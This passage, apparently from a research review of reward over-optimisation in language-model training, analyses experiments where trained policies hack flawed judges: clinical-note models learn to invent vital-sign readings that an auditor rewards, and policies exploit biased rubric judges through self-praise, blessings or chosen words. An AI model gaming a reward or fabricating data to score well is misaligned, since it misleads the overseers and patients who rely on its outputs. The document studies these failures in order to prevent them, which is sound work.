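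To test the bonus method, the researchers ran each optimiser three times in each of the 486 settings, starting from π_j. They counted a run as successful if it came within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the exact envelope.

| β | Natural gradient | Adam, exact gradients | Adam, gradients from 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 486 of 486 | 486 of 486 | 486 of 486 |
| 2 | 486 of 486 | 486 of 486 | 459 of 486 |
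| 6 | 486 of 486 | 270 of 486 | 81 of 486 |

The natural gradient needed at most 128 updates, while Adam was given 2,048. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference in speed. It proves that for a single choice among outputs, with exact gradients, the bound on the largest error in any log-probability shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The factor does not depend on the number of outputs or on how rare they are. If each step removes a tenth of the error, 128 steps leave about 1/700,000 of it. The ordinary gradient for an output is proportional to the output's current probability, so it is tiny for outputs to which π_j gives almost no probability, and those are the outputs the bonus is meant to make more likely. A batch of 256 samples will usually contain none of them.

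In the two-answer study, the envelope learned from the bonus was accurate enough to replace the exact one, because using it changed the final error by at most 0.006 percentage points.

### From a few outputs to text

The simulations establish the mechanism exactly: base-model labels miss rare overrated outputs, and training then moves the policy onto them. How many labels a language-model developer would need is a separate question that depends on how well each correction generalises. Under the local rule, corrections hardly generalise, though in the two-answer study a label on an answer applied to both orders in which the prompt could list the two choices. When Dandapanthula and colleagues confined each label to the exact prompt, the error after 64 envelope draws was 27.7% instead of 20.3%. Across four panels of different sizes, the number of draws needed grew in proportion to the number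 of questions, because a label for one question has no effect on another.

Learned judges can generalise much further. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose developers calibrated its probabilities before training a policy on them. They then tested the judge on 25,600 of the policy's own answers, none of which they had used for calibration. The judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a softmax judge built on the same model. A rule that changes only the labelled outputs could not improve the scores of new answers, so the simulations may overstate the number of labels required. They also leave out the risk that a correction spreads to outputs the judge had scored correctly.

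The envelope depends on the size of the output space. In the simulations, every state is common enough under π_j for the envelope to even out the probabilities, but for clinical notes of several hundred words, the envelope at these settings would be almost the same as π_j. The success of nearly uniform labelling among five states is therefore weak evidence that the envelope would work on text.

Training may also fail to reach the exact tilt. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. As β grows, the exact tilt approaches the base model restricted to valid outputs, but a neural network may be unable to represent that distribution. An example with five outputs compares two imperfect policies. The first is within a total variation distance of 0.07 of the ideal distribution and is valid 93% of the time. The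 second is 0.54 away, gives 88% of its probability to a single output and is valid 98% of the time. Once β exceeds about 16, the second policy scores higher on the KL-regularised objective. If training on the judge produced such a concentrated policy instead of π_j, a rejection sampler would have very few other outputs to choose from, and the developer could miss errors that they would have found with the exact envelope.

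## Training experiments with language models

Two recent papers test these ideas on language models that write free text. Dandapanthula and colleagues vary which outputs receive labels, while Wang and colleagues vary how the policy hedges. Both papers use another model in place of the true reward.

### Eight labelled notes and a new rubric

In the clinical experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues, the base model, Qwen3-4B, writes a note for each transcript of a doctor-patient conversation. The judge is a Qwen3-8B model that scores completeness, the same auditor that gave full marks to a note with invented vital signs. The reference scorer, GPT-5.6 Terra, rates each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counts unsupported claims and invented values. A note counts as a severe fabrication if it contains at least three invented vital-sign values.

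Each run has three steps:

- The reference scorer labels eight notes, one from each of eight conversations. They come either from the base model or, by rejection sampling, from the envelope. The sampler draws on a model that the researchers first trained on the uncorrected auditor for 64 updates.
- A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrites the auditor's rubric. It sees the transcripts, the notes and both sets of scores, and its instructions require every change to answer a disagreement in those notes.
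- The auditor applies the new rubric to a fixed pool of 256 base-model notes, 16 for each of 16 conversations. Within each conversation, the researchers pair the best note with the worst and the second best with the second worst. They then train the base model on these 32 comparisons with DPO for 32, 64 or 128 updates.

The experiments used three seeds, each with its own labelled notes, rubric and training run, and scored 64 notes per seed on 16 new conversations. The table gives the pooled results with 95% intervals in brackets.

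| Updates | Severe fabrication, base-model labels | Severe fabrication, envelope labels | Quality, base-model labels | Quality, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.6% (0–4.7) | 1.6% (0–4.7) | 0.651 (0.608–0.693) | 0.651 (0.608–0.693) |
| 32 | 0.5% (0–2.1) | 0.5% (0–2.1) | 0.663 (0.608–0.711) | 0.659 (0.622–0.695) |
| 64 | 15.1% (4.7–27.6) | 2.1% (0–6.2) | 0.589 (0.547–0.625) | 0.666 (0.628–0.700) |
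| 128 | 19.8% (4.7–42.2) | 1.0% (0–4.2) | 0.563 (0.505–0.623) | 0.658 (0.607–0.702) |

After 32 updates, the choice of labels makes no difference. After 128 updates, envelope labels lead by 0.095 in quality (0.049 to 0.150) and by 18.8 percentage points in severe fabrication (4.7 to 40.6).

Envelope labels prevented the harm, but training with them brought no clear benefit. The notes' quality according to the reference scorer was 0.658 after 128 updates, against 0.651 for the untrained model, a difference well within the margin of error. The original auditor's completeness score rose from 0.830 to 0.852 over the same period.

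The rewritten rubrics show how the two sets of labels led to different policies. Dandapanthula and colleagues print both rubrics for one seed. The rubric based on base-model notes already includes a warning that normal vital signs do not justify inventing individual readings. But invented readings only cap the category at 1 point out of 2, unless the invention is pervasive, which scores 0. A note with no vital information also scores 0. If the doctor never mentions vital signs, an honest note therefore scores 0 in that category, while an invented set of readings can still score 1. Under the rubric based on envelope notes, any fabricated set of readings scores 0, and missing information does not count as a defect if the conversation never contained it.

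In all three seeds, the envelope rubrics give invented numbers the minimum score, while the base-model rubrics only cap or reduce the score. This differs from the mechanism in the theorems, where base-model labels miss the error entirely. Here the editor detected the error well enough to write a rule against inventing readings, but the penalty was too weak.

### Variation between runs

One seed produced 26 of the 38 severe fabrications after 128 updates with base-model labels. The other two seeds produced 12 in 128 notes, or 9%. The untrained rate of 1.6% is one note out of 64. But in every seed, training with base-model labels led to lower quality than the untrained model had.

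Dandapanthula and colleagues also repeated the training for one seed with the same labelled notes and rubrics. After 64 updates, the original run had 13 severe fabrications in 64 notes with the base-model rubric and none with the envelope rubric. Two further runs had 15 in 128 and 10 in 128. The quality gaps in those runs were 0.011 (−0.023 to 0.045) and 0.070 (0.027 to 0.111). The envelope rubric did better each time, but it produced no severe fabrications in one run and several in others. With only three seeds, the pooled intervals capture this variation roughly at best.

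Base-model labels improved little on a control trained on the original rubric without any labels. With the same seed, the control had a quality of 0.528 and 15 severe fabrications in 64 notes, compared with 0.573 and 13 for base-model labels.

The researchers had also run the experiment once with older and larger models. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, Qwen2.5-72B was the auditor, and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the rubric and scored, from 0 to 18, 1,600 notes for each policy.

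| Policy | Average reference score | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.36 | 0.81% (0.48–1.39) |
| Trained on the original rubric | 10.25 | 22.12% (20.2–24.2) |
| Base-model labels | 10.70 | 17.38% (15.6–19.3) |
| Envelope labels | 12.62 | 0.19% (0.06–0.55) |

This run fits the theory more closely. The eight base-model notes revealed only one disagreement, about the plan section, so the editor added a penalty there and left the credit for vital signs alone. The envelope notes led to penalties in four sections. The narrow intervals reflect the number of notes scored, but there was only one rubric and one training run per row, so they don't measure how much a repeat would differ. Substantive fabrication of some kind was also common, appearing in 71.9% of the untrained model's notes and still in 65.3% with envelope labels.

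### Labelling the judge-optimised model's own notes

A developer could also skip the rejection step and label notes from π_j, the model trained on the uncorrected auditor, directly. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this with the newer models after 64 updates. They also tested a version of the envelope sampler that keeps about half the notes instead of 80%, which moves it further from π_j. Each row of the table pools 192 notes.

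| Source of the labelled notes | Quality | Severe fabrications | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.589 | 29 | 6.72 |
| Envelope, keeping about 50% | 0.630 | 11 | – |
| Envelope, keeping about 80% | 0.666 | 4 | 4.62 |
| π_j, keeping everything | 0.680 | 1 | 3.56 |

Labelling π_j's own notes did at least as well as labelling the envelope's. Quality was 0.014 higher for π_j (interval −0.029 to 0.057), and the envelope had 1.06 more unsupported claims per note (0.28 to 2.03). The two sources supplied mostly the same evidence, since 17 of the 24 labelled notes were identical.

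Results got worse the more strongly the sampler reweighted π_j's notes. The differences between neighbouring rows are small relative to the noise (the interval for the difference in quality between the two envelope versions runs from −0.011 to 0.078), but no result in the table favours reweighting. The clinical experiment is therefore good evidence for labelling the outputs of a policy trained against the judge, but it provides no evidence for the envelope formula itself. Dandapanthula and colleagues point out that labelling π_j's outputs is one round of the established practice of collecting fresh feedback on the latest model.

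Their explanation is that reweighting helps when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts, as in the simulation where π_j nearly always produced the single most overrated state. In the clinical task, invented readings seem to be the main problem, and π_j produces them often enough that they appear among eight notes. A rewritten rubric also generalises from one labelled note to others, unlike the simulation's local rule. A test that favoured the envelope would need a judge with several unrelated errors of unequal size, including at least one that is too rare under π_j to appear among eight notes.

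Dandapanthula and colleagues did not run the π_j comparison for 128 updates or with the older models, so it is unknown whether the two sources would give different results under harder optimisation.

### The benchmark for regret-robust training

Wang and colleagues change the training algorithm and leave the reward model uncorrected. Their policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answers prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy reward model has about 184 million parameters. On 5,000 pairs of responses, it gives the higher score to the same response as a larger held-out reward model 85.7% of the time. They train the policy with each method for 300 updates, using five seeds and no KL penalty. Every five updates, both reward models score the policy's answers to 512 validation prompts.

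The table shows each method's highest held-out reward during training, measured as a gain over the initial policy. It also shows the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the initial policy at that point in training.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
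| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| DRO (worst-case value) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

BSPO assigns a very low value to text unlike the reward model's training data, and InfoRM subtracts a penalty that a second, compressed reward model computes for each response. The best version of DRRO beats GRPO by 0.16 points. Wang and colleagues show the spread between seeds as shaded bands around their curves but give no uncertainty interval for the difference between peaks.

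The hard version of DRRO, which gives the whole bonus to one response in each group, follows the theorem most directly. It peaked below both GRPO and PPO, which do not hedge against reward-model error. The size of the bonus may be part of the reason. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, a response that receives the default fixed bonus of 40 points ends up about 3.9 standard deviations above average, while a one-point difference in score between two other responses becomes only 0.1 standard deviations. Each update therefore mostly trains the policy to imitate the response that received the bonus.

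Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the algorithm, combining a hard or soft bonus with a fixed or growing radius. The soft bonus and the growing radius each improved the results. Both changes also move the algorithm further from the exact solution.

The growing radius was ten times the estimated KL divergence. If the code sums the divergence over a whole response, as the formula does, the radius was above 300 when the best version peaked, compared with 40 in the fixed setting. By the paper's conversion, that allows an error of roughly 20 points for every possible string, so this setting is even closer than the fixed one to the limit where the exact policy is uniform. Its success must therefore come from something other than the water-filling solution. Recording the bonuses that responses received would help identify the cause.

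The appendix repeats the comparison with two other proxies and presents the results as curves. With the original proxy before fine-tuning, agreement with the held-out model was 73.6%, the methods differed more, and the held-out reward deteriorated more visibly. With a larger proxy of about 435 million parameters, agreement was 95.2% and all methods had similar curves. Hedging mattered less with the better reward model, as one would expect if it helps by limiting the harm from the proxy's errors.

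### Other uses of the held-out scorer

Wang and colleagues never used the held-out reward model to supply rewards during policy training, but it still influenced the experiment. They used it to label the 20,000 comparisons on which they fine-tuned the main proxy, and they based their first guess for the radius on its disagreement with the proxy on a pilot sample. They also used it to tune the remaining settings on validation prompts. They describe only one validation set, so the same 512 prompts may have served for both tuning and the reported results.

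Tuning could account for some of DRRO's lead. Wang and colleagues describe a search over more than 35 combinations of radius, temperature and type of bonus for DRRO, but no such search for the baselines. The chosen multiple of the KL divergence, ten, was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better. A fair comparison would give GRPO and DRO as many tuning attempts, then score the chosen version of each method on new prompts with a reward model not used in the tuning.

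Reporting the peak also assumes that the developer can see the held-out reward and stop training when it peaks. A developer with only the proxy would see its score still rising and might keep training. The table doesn't show how much held-out reward each method would then lose, although hedging is mainly meant to prevent that loss.

Wang and colleagues treat a smaller gap between proxy and held-out reward as a sign of less reward hacking. The gap is 1.10 for the best DRRO version and 1.15 for PPO. But the proxy and held-out reward models have different scales, so a point on one is not equal to a point on the other, even when both rank responses the same way. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how widely each model's scores are spread.

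### Scores without a measurement of regret

None of these results measures regret, because that requires a comparison with the policy that is best for the true reward, and neither team trained a policy on its reference scorer. Doing so would have been practical in the clinical experiment, where the team already used the reference scorer on 192 notes for every setting. The scorer could have ranked the same pool of 256 notes for DPO training. The resulting policy would show how much quality was achievable with that pool and training method. If it also reached only about 0.66, envelope labels would have left little to gain. A result of 0.80 would mean that they prevented fabrication but missed most of the possible improvement.

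The held-out model in the DRRO benchmark is small enough to score every response during training. A GRPO run with that model as the reward would estimate how far 1.43 falls short of what the algorithm could achieve with the right reward. Such runs would still underestimate regret as the theorems define it, because practical training does not reach the exact optimum.

The reference scorers can also be wrong. No physician reviewed the clinical notes. In the newer clinical experiment, the scorer and the rubric editor are both GPT-5.6 models, and in the older one a single model did both jobs, so the editor may have written rules that favour what the scorer happens to rate highly. In the DRRO benchmark, the main proxy and the held-out model are both DeBERTa networks, and the proxy was trained on the held-out model's labels. An error common to both would raise both scores and go unnoticed.

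All the policies are small by current standards, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A stronger policy might invent fewer readings, or it might find errors in the judge that these models miss.

### Does pessimism about value cost too much?

Wang and colleagues attribute DRO's low peak of 0.79 to excessive pessimism, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. An overly cautious policy would give up proxy reward or stay close to the initial model. At its peak, DRO had a proxy reward of 2.55 and a KL divergence of 33.3, almost the same as the best DRRO version. Its gain according to the held-out model was much smaller, which looks more like reward hacking than caution. The shape of the ball may be responsible, because maximising worst-case value over an L1 ball spreads probability evenly among the highest-scoring responses, whether or not the proxy's scores for them are reliable. DRO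 also used a fixed radius, so comparing it with the best DRRO version doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

Another reason the ensemble results are hard to interpret is that each ensemble combines five small reward models, none of which is the main proxy. A peak below GRPO's may therefore only mean that those models were worse. It is fairer to compare the two ensembles with each other. Subtracting the variance of the five scores raised the peak from 0.94 to 1.00, so a pessimistic correction did no harm in that comparison.

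Earlier work had tried to reduce the computation that pessimism requires. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ensemble with a single reward model and treats only its last layer as uncertain. That layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the response's features, e. A matrix M summarises the features in the training comparisons, and the uncertainty of a response's reward is b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where b sets the size of the confidence region. The uncertainty is larger for responses unlike those in the training data.

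An ensemble penalty uses a worst-case reward estimate for each response separately. AdvPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, instead uses the single set of reward-model weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. Suppose the policy produces two responses equally often and their features are exact opposites. Any error in the weights that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount, so the average reward is certain even though the individual rewards are uncertain. AdvPO therefore leaves the policy's value unchanged, whereas penalising each response would lower it.

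AdvPO also subtracts the reward of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, so adding a constant to every reward makes no difference. If g is the difference between the policy's average features and those of the references, the penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), which is zero when the two averages match. AdvPO is a compromise between worst-case value and minimax regret, because it guards against a poor result relative to one fixed alternative. Zhang and colleagues report that it improved on standard PPO and on earlier uncertainty penalties in evaluations that involved people.

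*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. Its method, PET, draws 64 responses to a prompt and picks the one the reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while keeping the model's predictions of the human comparisons accurate. Scores therefore fall only where the comparisons leave them uncertain.

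A one-billion-parameter policy was trained to summarise posts, and a larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy won, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

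Training without a KL penalty ruined the policy when the reward model was ordinary, but not when it was pessimistic. The best win rate with pessimism was 40.8%, close to the 40.2% achieved with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism was a substitute for the penalty rather than an improvement on it. Using both lowered the win rate to 36.0%. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

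Pessimism helped more clearly when the base policy stayed the same and the reward model chose the best of several samples. With 16 samples, the pessimistic reward model won 38.2% of comparisons and the ordinary one won 28.4%. The figures were 36.6% and 32.0% with 32 samples, 39.2% and 32.0% with 64, and 36.8% and 34.2% with 128.

The same study tested two other pessimistic methods, with mixed results. The adversarial method of Liu, Lu and colleagues won 34.0% of comparisons and the χ²-penalised method of Huang, Zhan and colleagues won 39.2%, while plain DPO won 38.8%. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the two methods scored 93.5% and 92.8%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 98.3% for PET.

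In the film-review task, the model that labelled the training comparisons also scores the final outputs, so the true reward is known. Because this reward cannot exceed 100%, the reward of PET's policy is at most 1.7 percentage points below that of any other policy. This bound is closer to a measurement of regret than any result from the other training experiments. However, the task is an easy case, because one simple property determines the reward.

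The experiments therefore disagree on whether pessimism about value sacrifices too much performance. The loss varied with the set of rewards that each method allowed for. PET and AdvPO use the comparison data to limit that set and measure value against a reference, while Wang and colleagues' DRO permits an error on any response, regardless of where the reward model's training data lie. The papers also evaluate policies at different points in training. Xu and colleagues compare trained policies without first selecting the checkpoint that the evaluator scored highest, so their comparison includes the full collapse to 7.2% under the ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues compare peak results, which leaves out what happens after GRPO's best checkpoint. Running PET, DRO and DRRO with the same reward model, and stopping each by a rule that uses only the proxy, would allow a direct comparison.

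## Whether the true reward lies in the ball

A robust method's guarantee applies only if the true reward is in its ball, and how much the method gives up depends on which rewards the ball contains. Developers typically cannot verify that the true reward is in the ball, as Dandapanthula and colleagues concede. A few labels can show that a ball is too small, but many more are needed to show that it is large enough, and for balls of some shapes no number of labels is enough.

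### What labels can show

Suppose a developer draws n outputs independently from one distribution, an expert labels them, and the judge agrees with every label. If the judge were wrong on a share p of that distribution, the chance of n agreements would be (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the developer can therefore rule out only values of p above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single error can be as large as 1, so the root-mean-square error could be as large as the square root of that bound.

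| Labels, all in agreement | Share on which the judge could still be wrong | Possible root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 0.56 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 0.21 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 |

Certifying an L2 radius of M on this scale takes about 3/M² labels, even when the judge makes no visible mistake. It also requires a limit on the size of any single error, because a rare output missing from the sample could otherwise make the root-mean-square error arbitrarily large.

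Sampling cannot certify a sup-norm radius, an oscillation cap or an unweighted L1 radius, because each depends on the errors on all strings and a sample leaves nearly all of them unlabelled. The scoring scale can sometimes supply a limit instead. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sup-norm radius of 1 always holds, but it also allows for a judge that is wrong about every string.

Rejecting a ball is much easier. The auditor gave full marks to the note with invented vital signs, while the reference scorer gave it 0.5. If the reference scorer is right, this note alone rules out every sup-norm ball with a radius below 0.5.

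Labels also give information only about the distribution that produced the labelled outputs, and training changes that distribution. In the clinical experiment, the original auditor's average score for the untrained model's notes was 0.18 higher than the reference scorer's. After 128 updates, the gap was 0.31 with base-model labels and 0.19 with envelope labels. The auditor used the same rubric each time, and only the notes had changed. A limit of 0.2 on the average error would have held before training but failed after the run with base-model labels.

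### The radii in use

The experiments set their radii in very different ways. In every row of the table except the last, M limits the standard deviation of the judge's error and S limits the error's oscillation. The last row concerns the L1 ball that Wang and colleagues use in DRRO.

| Experiment | Radius | Largest oscillation of the judge's error | Origin of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, equal version | M = 3.5, S = 7 | 7 | Calculated from the true reward |
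| Simulation, unequal version | M = 4.5, S = 9 | 9 | Calculated from the true reward |
| Sycophancy | M = 1.5, S = 3 | 3 | Fixed values |
| Clinical notes | M = 1, S from 2 to 256 | 2 | M fixed, S set by the sampler's acceptance rate |
| DRRO | 2.5 points per response | No limit from the scale | Initial guess from a pilot with a stronger scorer, then tuning |

In the simulations, Dandapanthula and colleagues set S to the judge's largest overrating, which they know because they specified the true reward. This makes the ball just large enough to contain the true reward. They also doubled M or S in a wider grid for testing the samplers, but never made the ball too small. The simulations therefore show how the envelope performs only in cases where the true reward lies in the ball.

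The sycophancy ball contains every reward that the scales allow. Judge scores lie between −1 and 1 and true rewards are 0 or −1, so the judge can overrate the wrong answer by at most 2 and underrate the correct one by at most 1. The error therefore has an oscillation of at most 3 and a standard deviation of at most 1.5. Both radii equal these limits, so the true reward would be in the ball even if the judge scored answers at random.

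If the true reward is certain to lie in the ball, the guarantee is also weak. At β = 4, the version of the regret bound that uses only the radii is about 36, but even a policy that always gave the wrong answer would have a regret of only about 1.9 if the base model is wrong 3.1% of the time.

The clinical radii are at least as generous. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1 and S = 2 cover every possible error. At the experiment's β of 10, the radius-only bound is at least 20 when S = 2 and at least 327,680 when S = 256.

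DRRO's radius is the only one in the table that starts from a measurement of a learned reward model. But the pilot uses responses from the initial policy, where the proxy's error is likely to be smallest. A harmless constant difference between the two scorers also counts as error unless the developer first puts them on a common scale. The default radius allows an average error of 2.5 points per response, about as much as the proxy reward had gained when the best DRRO run peaked.

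These radii are more like tuning settings than beliefs about the judge. A developer who believed a radius was correct would state it before training and drop it if new labels contradicted it. But new labels can't contradict a value of S that was chosen so that a sampler keeps 80% of its draws.

Dandapanthula and colleagues reply that the assumption leads to simple algorithms that work well in practice. This is a reasonable defence of an algorithm, since many useful methods come from idealised models. But it means that only the experiments support the method, and the regret bound adds no assurance that it will work on a new task. The radius also has to be tuned, and a developer without a stronger scorer would have to use expert labels for that as well as for correcting the judge.

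### How wrong real judges are

Before training against any judge, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often several candidate judges made mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and each judge decided which rubric criteria the answers met. The table compares these decisions with the majority vote of three frontier models. Each figure is a share of all criteria.

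| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly denied, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly denied, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

On ordinary answers, such mistakes change the total score only slightly. The rubrics average about 26 criteria per prompt. If the criteria had equal weight and the mistakes were independent, GPT-4o-mini would overrate medical answers by 0.035 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures would be 0.016 and 0.055. An L2 ball of radius 0.1 under the base model would seem adequate for either judge.

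Training then makes the mistakes more frequent. In science, the panel unanimously rejected 63% of the criteria GPT-4o-mini newly credited early in training, and 75% of those it newly credited by the end. In medicine, the share rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept improving.

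Training the policies mainly produced more of the mistakes that the judges were already making, rather than new kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, it credited something that the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a match that was too loose, such as one on the general topic. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge.

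Small errors can therefore add up to a large one. If vague but wide-ranging answers tend to get credit they don't deserve, one such answer can get it on many criteria at once, so the errors no longer average out. The calculation above, which treats mistakes as independent, would then badly underestimate the error on the trained policy's outputs.

The total score can also be badly wrong when each criterion is judged correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under the usual weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones. With 26 equally weighted criteria, an answer that omits an urgent warning but meets all the others scores 0.96, even if a physician would consider it worthless.

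Rubrics also leave out much of what makes an answer bad. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of content or features, while only 9% went to checking that claims were true or that undesirable content was absent. After training with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 86% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they did not. The size of the error therefore depends on what counts as the true reward, because GPT-OSS-120B is close to a careful reading of the rubric, while the rubric is much further from overall quality.

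### Errors of the same size with different effects

A controlled experiment suggests that the radius predicts the harm poorly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge, a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions or on an instruction-following task, with one bias per run.

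The clean judge, without the bonus, stood in for the true reward, so all eight biased judges had the same largest error, 0.5. A sup-norm bound does not distinguish between them. The table shows the six runs in which reward hacking occurred. The odds ratio compares the odds of the habit in successful answers with its odds in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. The last column gives the trained model's benchmark score, followed by the score after training without the bonus.

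| Task | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |

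Hacking tended to begin earlier when the habit was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on the task then reinforces the habit along with the good answers. Self-praise took longest to spread but did the most damage on both tasks. The policy never exploited the bias in the other two runs, which paired the format bias with medical questions and the blessing bias with instructions. The paper suggests that these habits were too rare for the policy to discover.

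The size of the bonus mattered less than it would in an exact tilt, where its effect is exponential. The format habit took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The format was hard for the small model, which produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly. A larger bonus did make hacking start earlier. Nearly all the analysis uses one small policy, so stronger models might also exploit the rarer or more difficult habits.

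Errors can also be very large on unusual inputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues in which "null models", which give the same fixed response to every question, achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks. A sup-norm ball that covered such responses would have to be almost as wide as the scoring scale. Errors can also cluster among the best outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimisation to judges that cannot reliably tell excellent responses from merely great ones. The base model rarely produces such responses.

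On ordinary outputs, a good judge's errors are mostly small and frequent, but many of them share a cause. In the training experiments, most of the damage came from these shared errors, after the policy had learned to trigger them more often. Errors on extremely rare outputs can be much larger, but there is weaker evidence that policies find them in ordinary training.

### Estimating the error with few expert labels

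Most of these measurements compare one model with another. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared each member of their panel with human graders in medicine and science. The macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to met and unmet criteria, were between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. This is similar to the agreement between human graders on comparable benchmarks, but well short of full agreement. A judge that agrees with the panel on 92% of criteria could therefore be closer to physicians than the panel is, or further away.

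Disagreement among experts also inflates an estimated radius. If an expert's scores vary by 0.15 around the true reward and the judge's error is 0.10, the root-mean-square difference between expert and judge is 0.18. The developer can remove this bias by collecting two independent labels for each output, subtracting the judge's score from each label, and averaging the product of the two differences over many outputs. The experts' independent mistakes cancel on average, which leaves the judge's mean squared error.

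A stronger model can reduce the number of expert labels needed. The developer averages the squared difference between the judge and the stronger model over thousands of outputs. An expert also labels a small random subset. For each output in that subset, the developer takes the squared difference between the judge and the expert and subtracts the squared difference between the judge and the stronger model. The developer then adds the average of these corrections to the first average. The estimate is unbiased however poor the stronger model is, and it is precise if that model is usually close to the expert. If the corrections have half the standard deviation of the judge's squared error, 100 expert labels give as precise an estimate as 400 would alone.

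*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to fit a reward model. The method adds an auxiliary model's predicted preferences on fresh responses and subtracts its predictions on the responses that people have compared. If the base model's response probabilities are known, the two terms cancel on average and mainly reduce noise. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, responses from the resulting policies won 77–81% of comparisons with responses from existing methods. But the method cannot reveal a rare error that the auxiliary model shares with the judge and that no person has labelled.

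Moving an estimate from one policy to another takes many labels. A developer can reweight base-model labels by how much more likely each output is under the trained policy than under the base model, but a few outputs then dominate the average. In the first toy case, which uses invented vital signs, about 360 base-model labels would be only as informative as 10 labels from the plug-in policy.

Checking the error repeatedly during training is more reliable. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge score the same answers every 20 steps, on prompts unlike those used in training. The developer tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge credits and the average gap between the two judges' scores. Errors that both judges make may still go undetected.

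Trouble can also be detected without a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely those answers are without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the judge's own score kept rising, so it never showed that training should stop.

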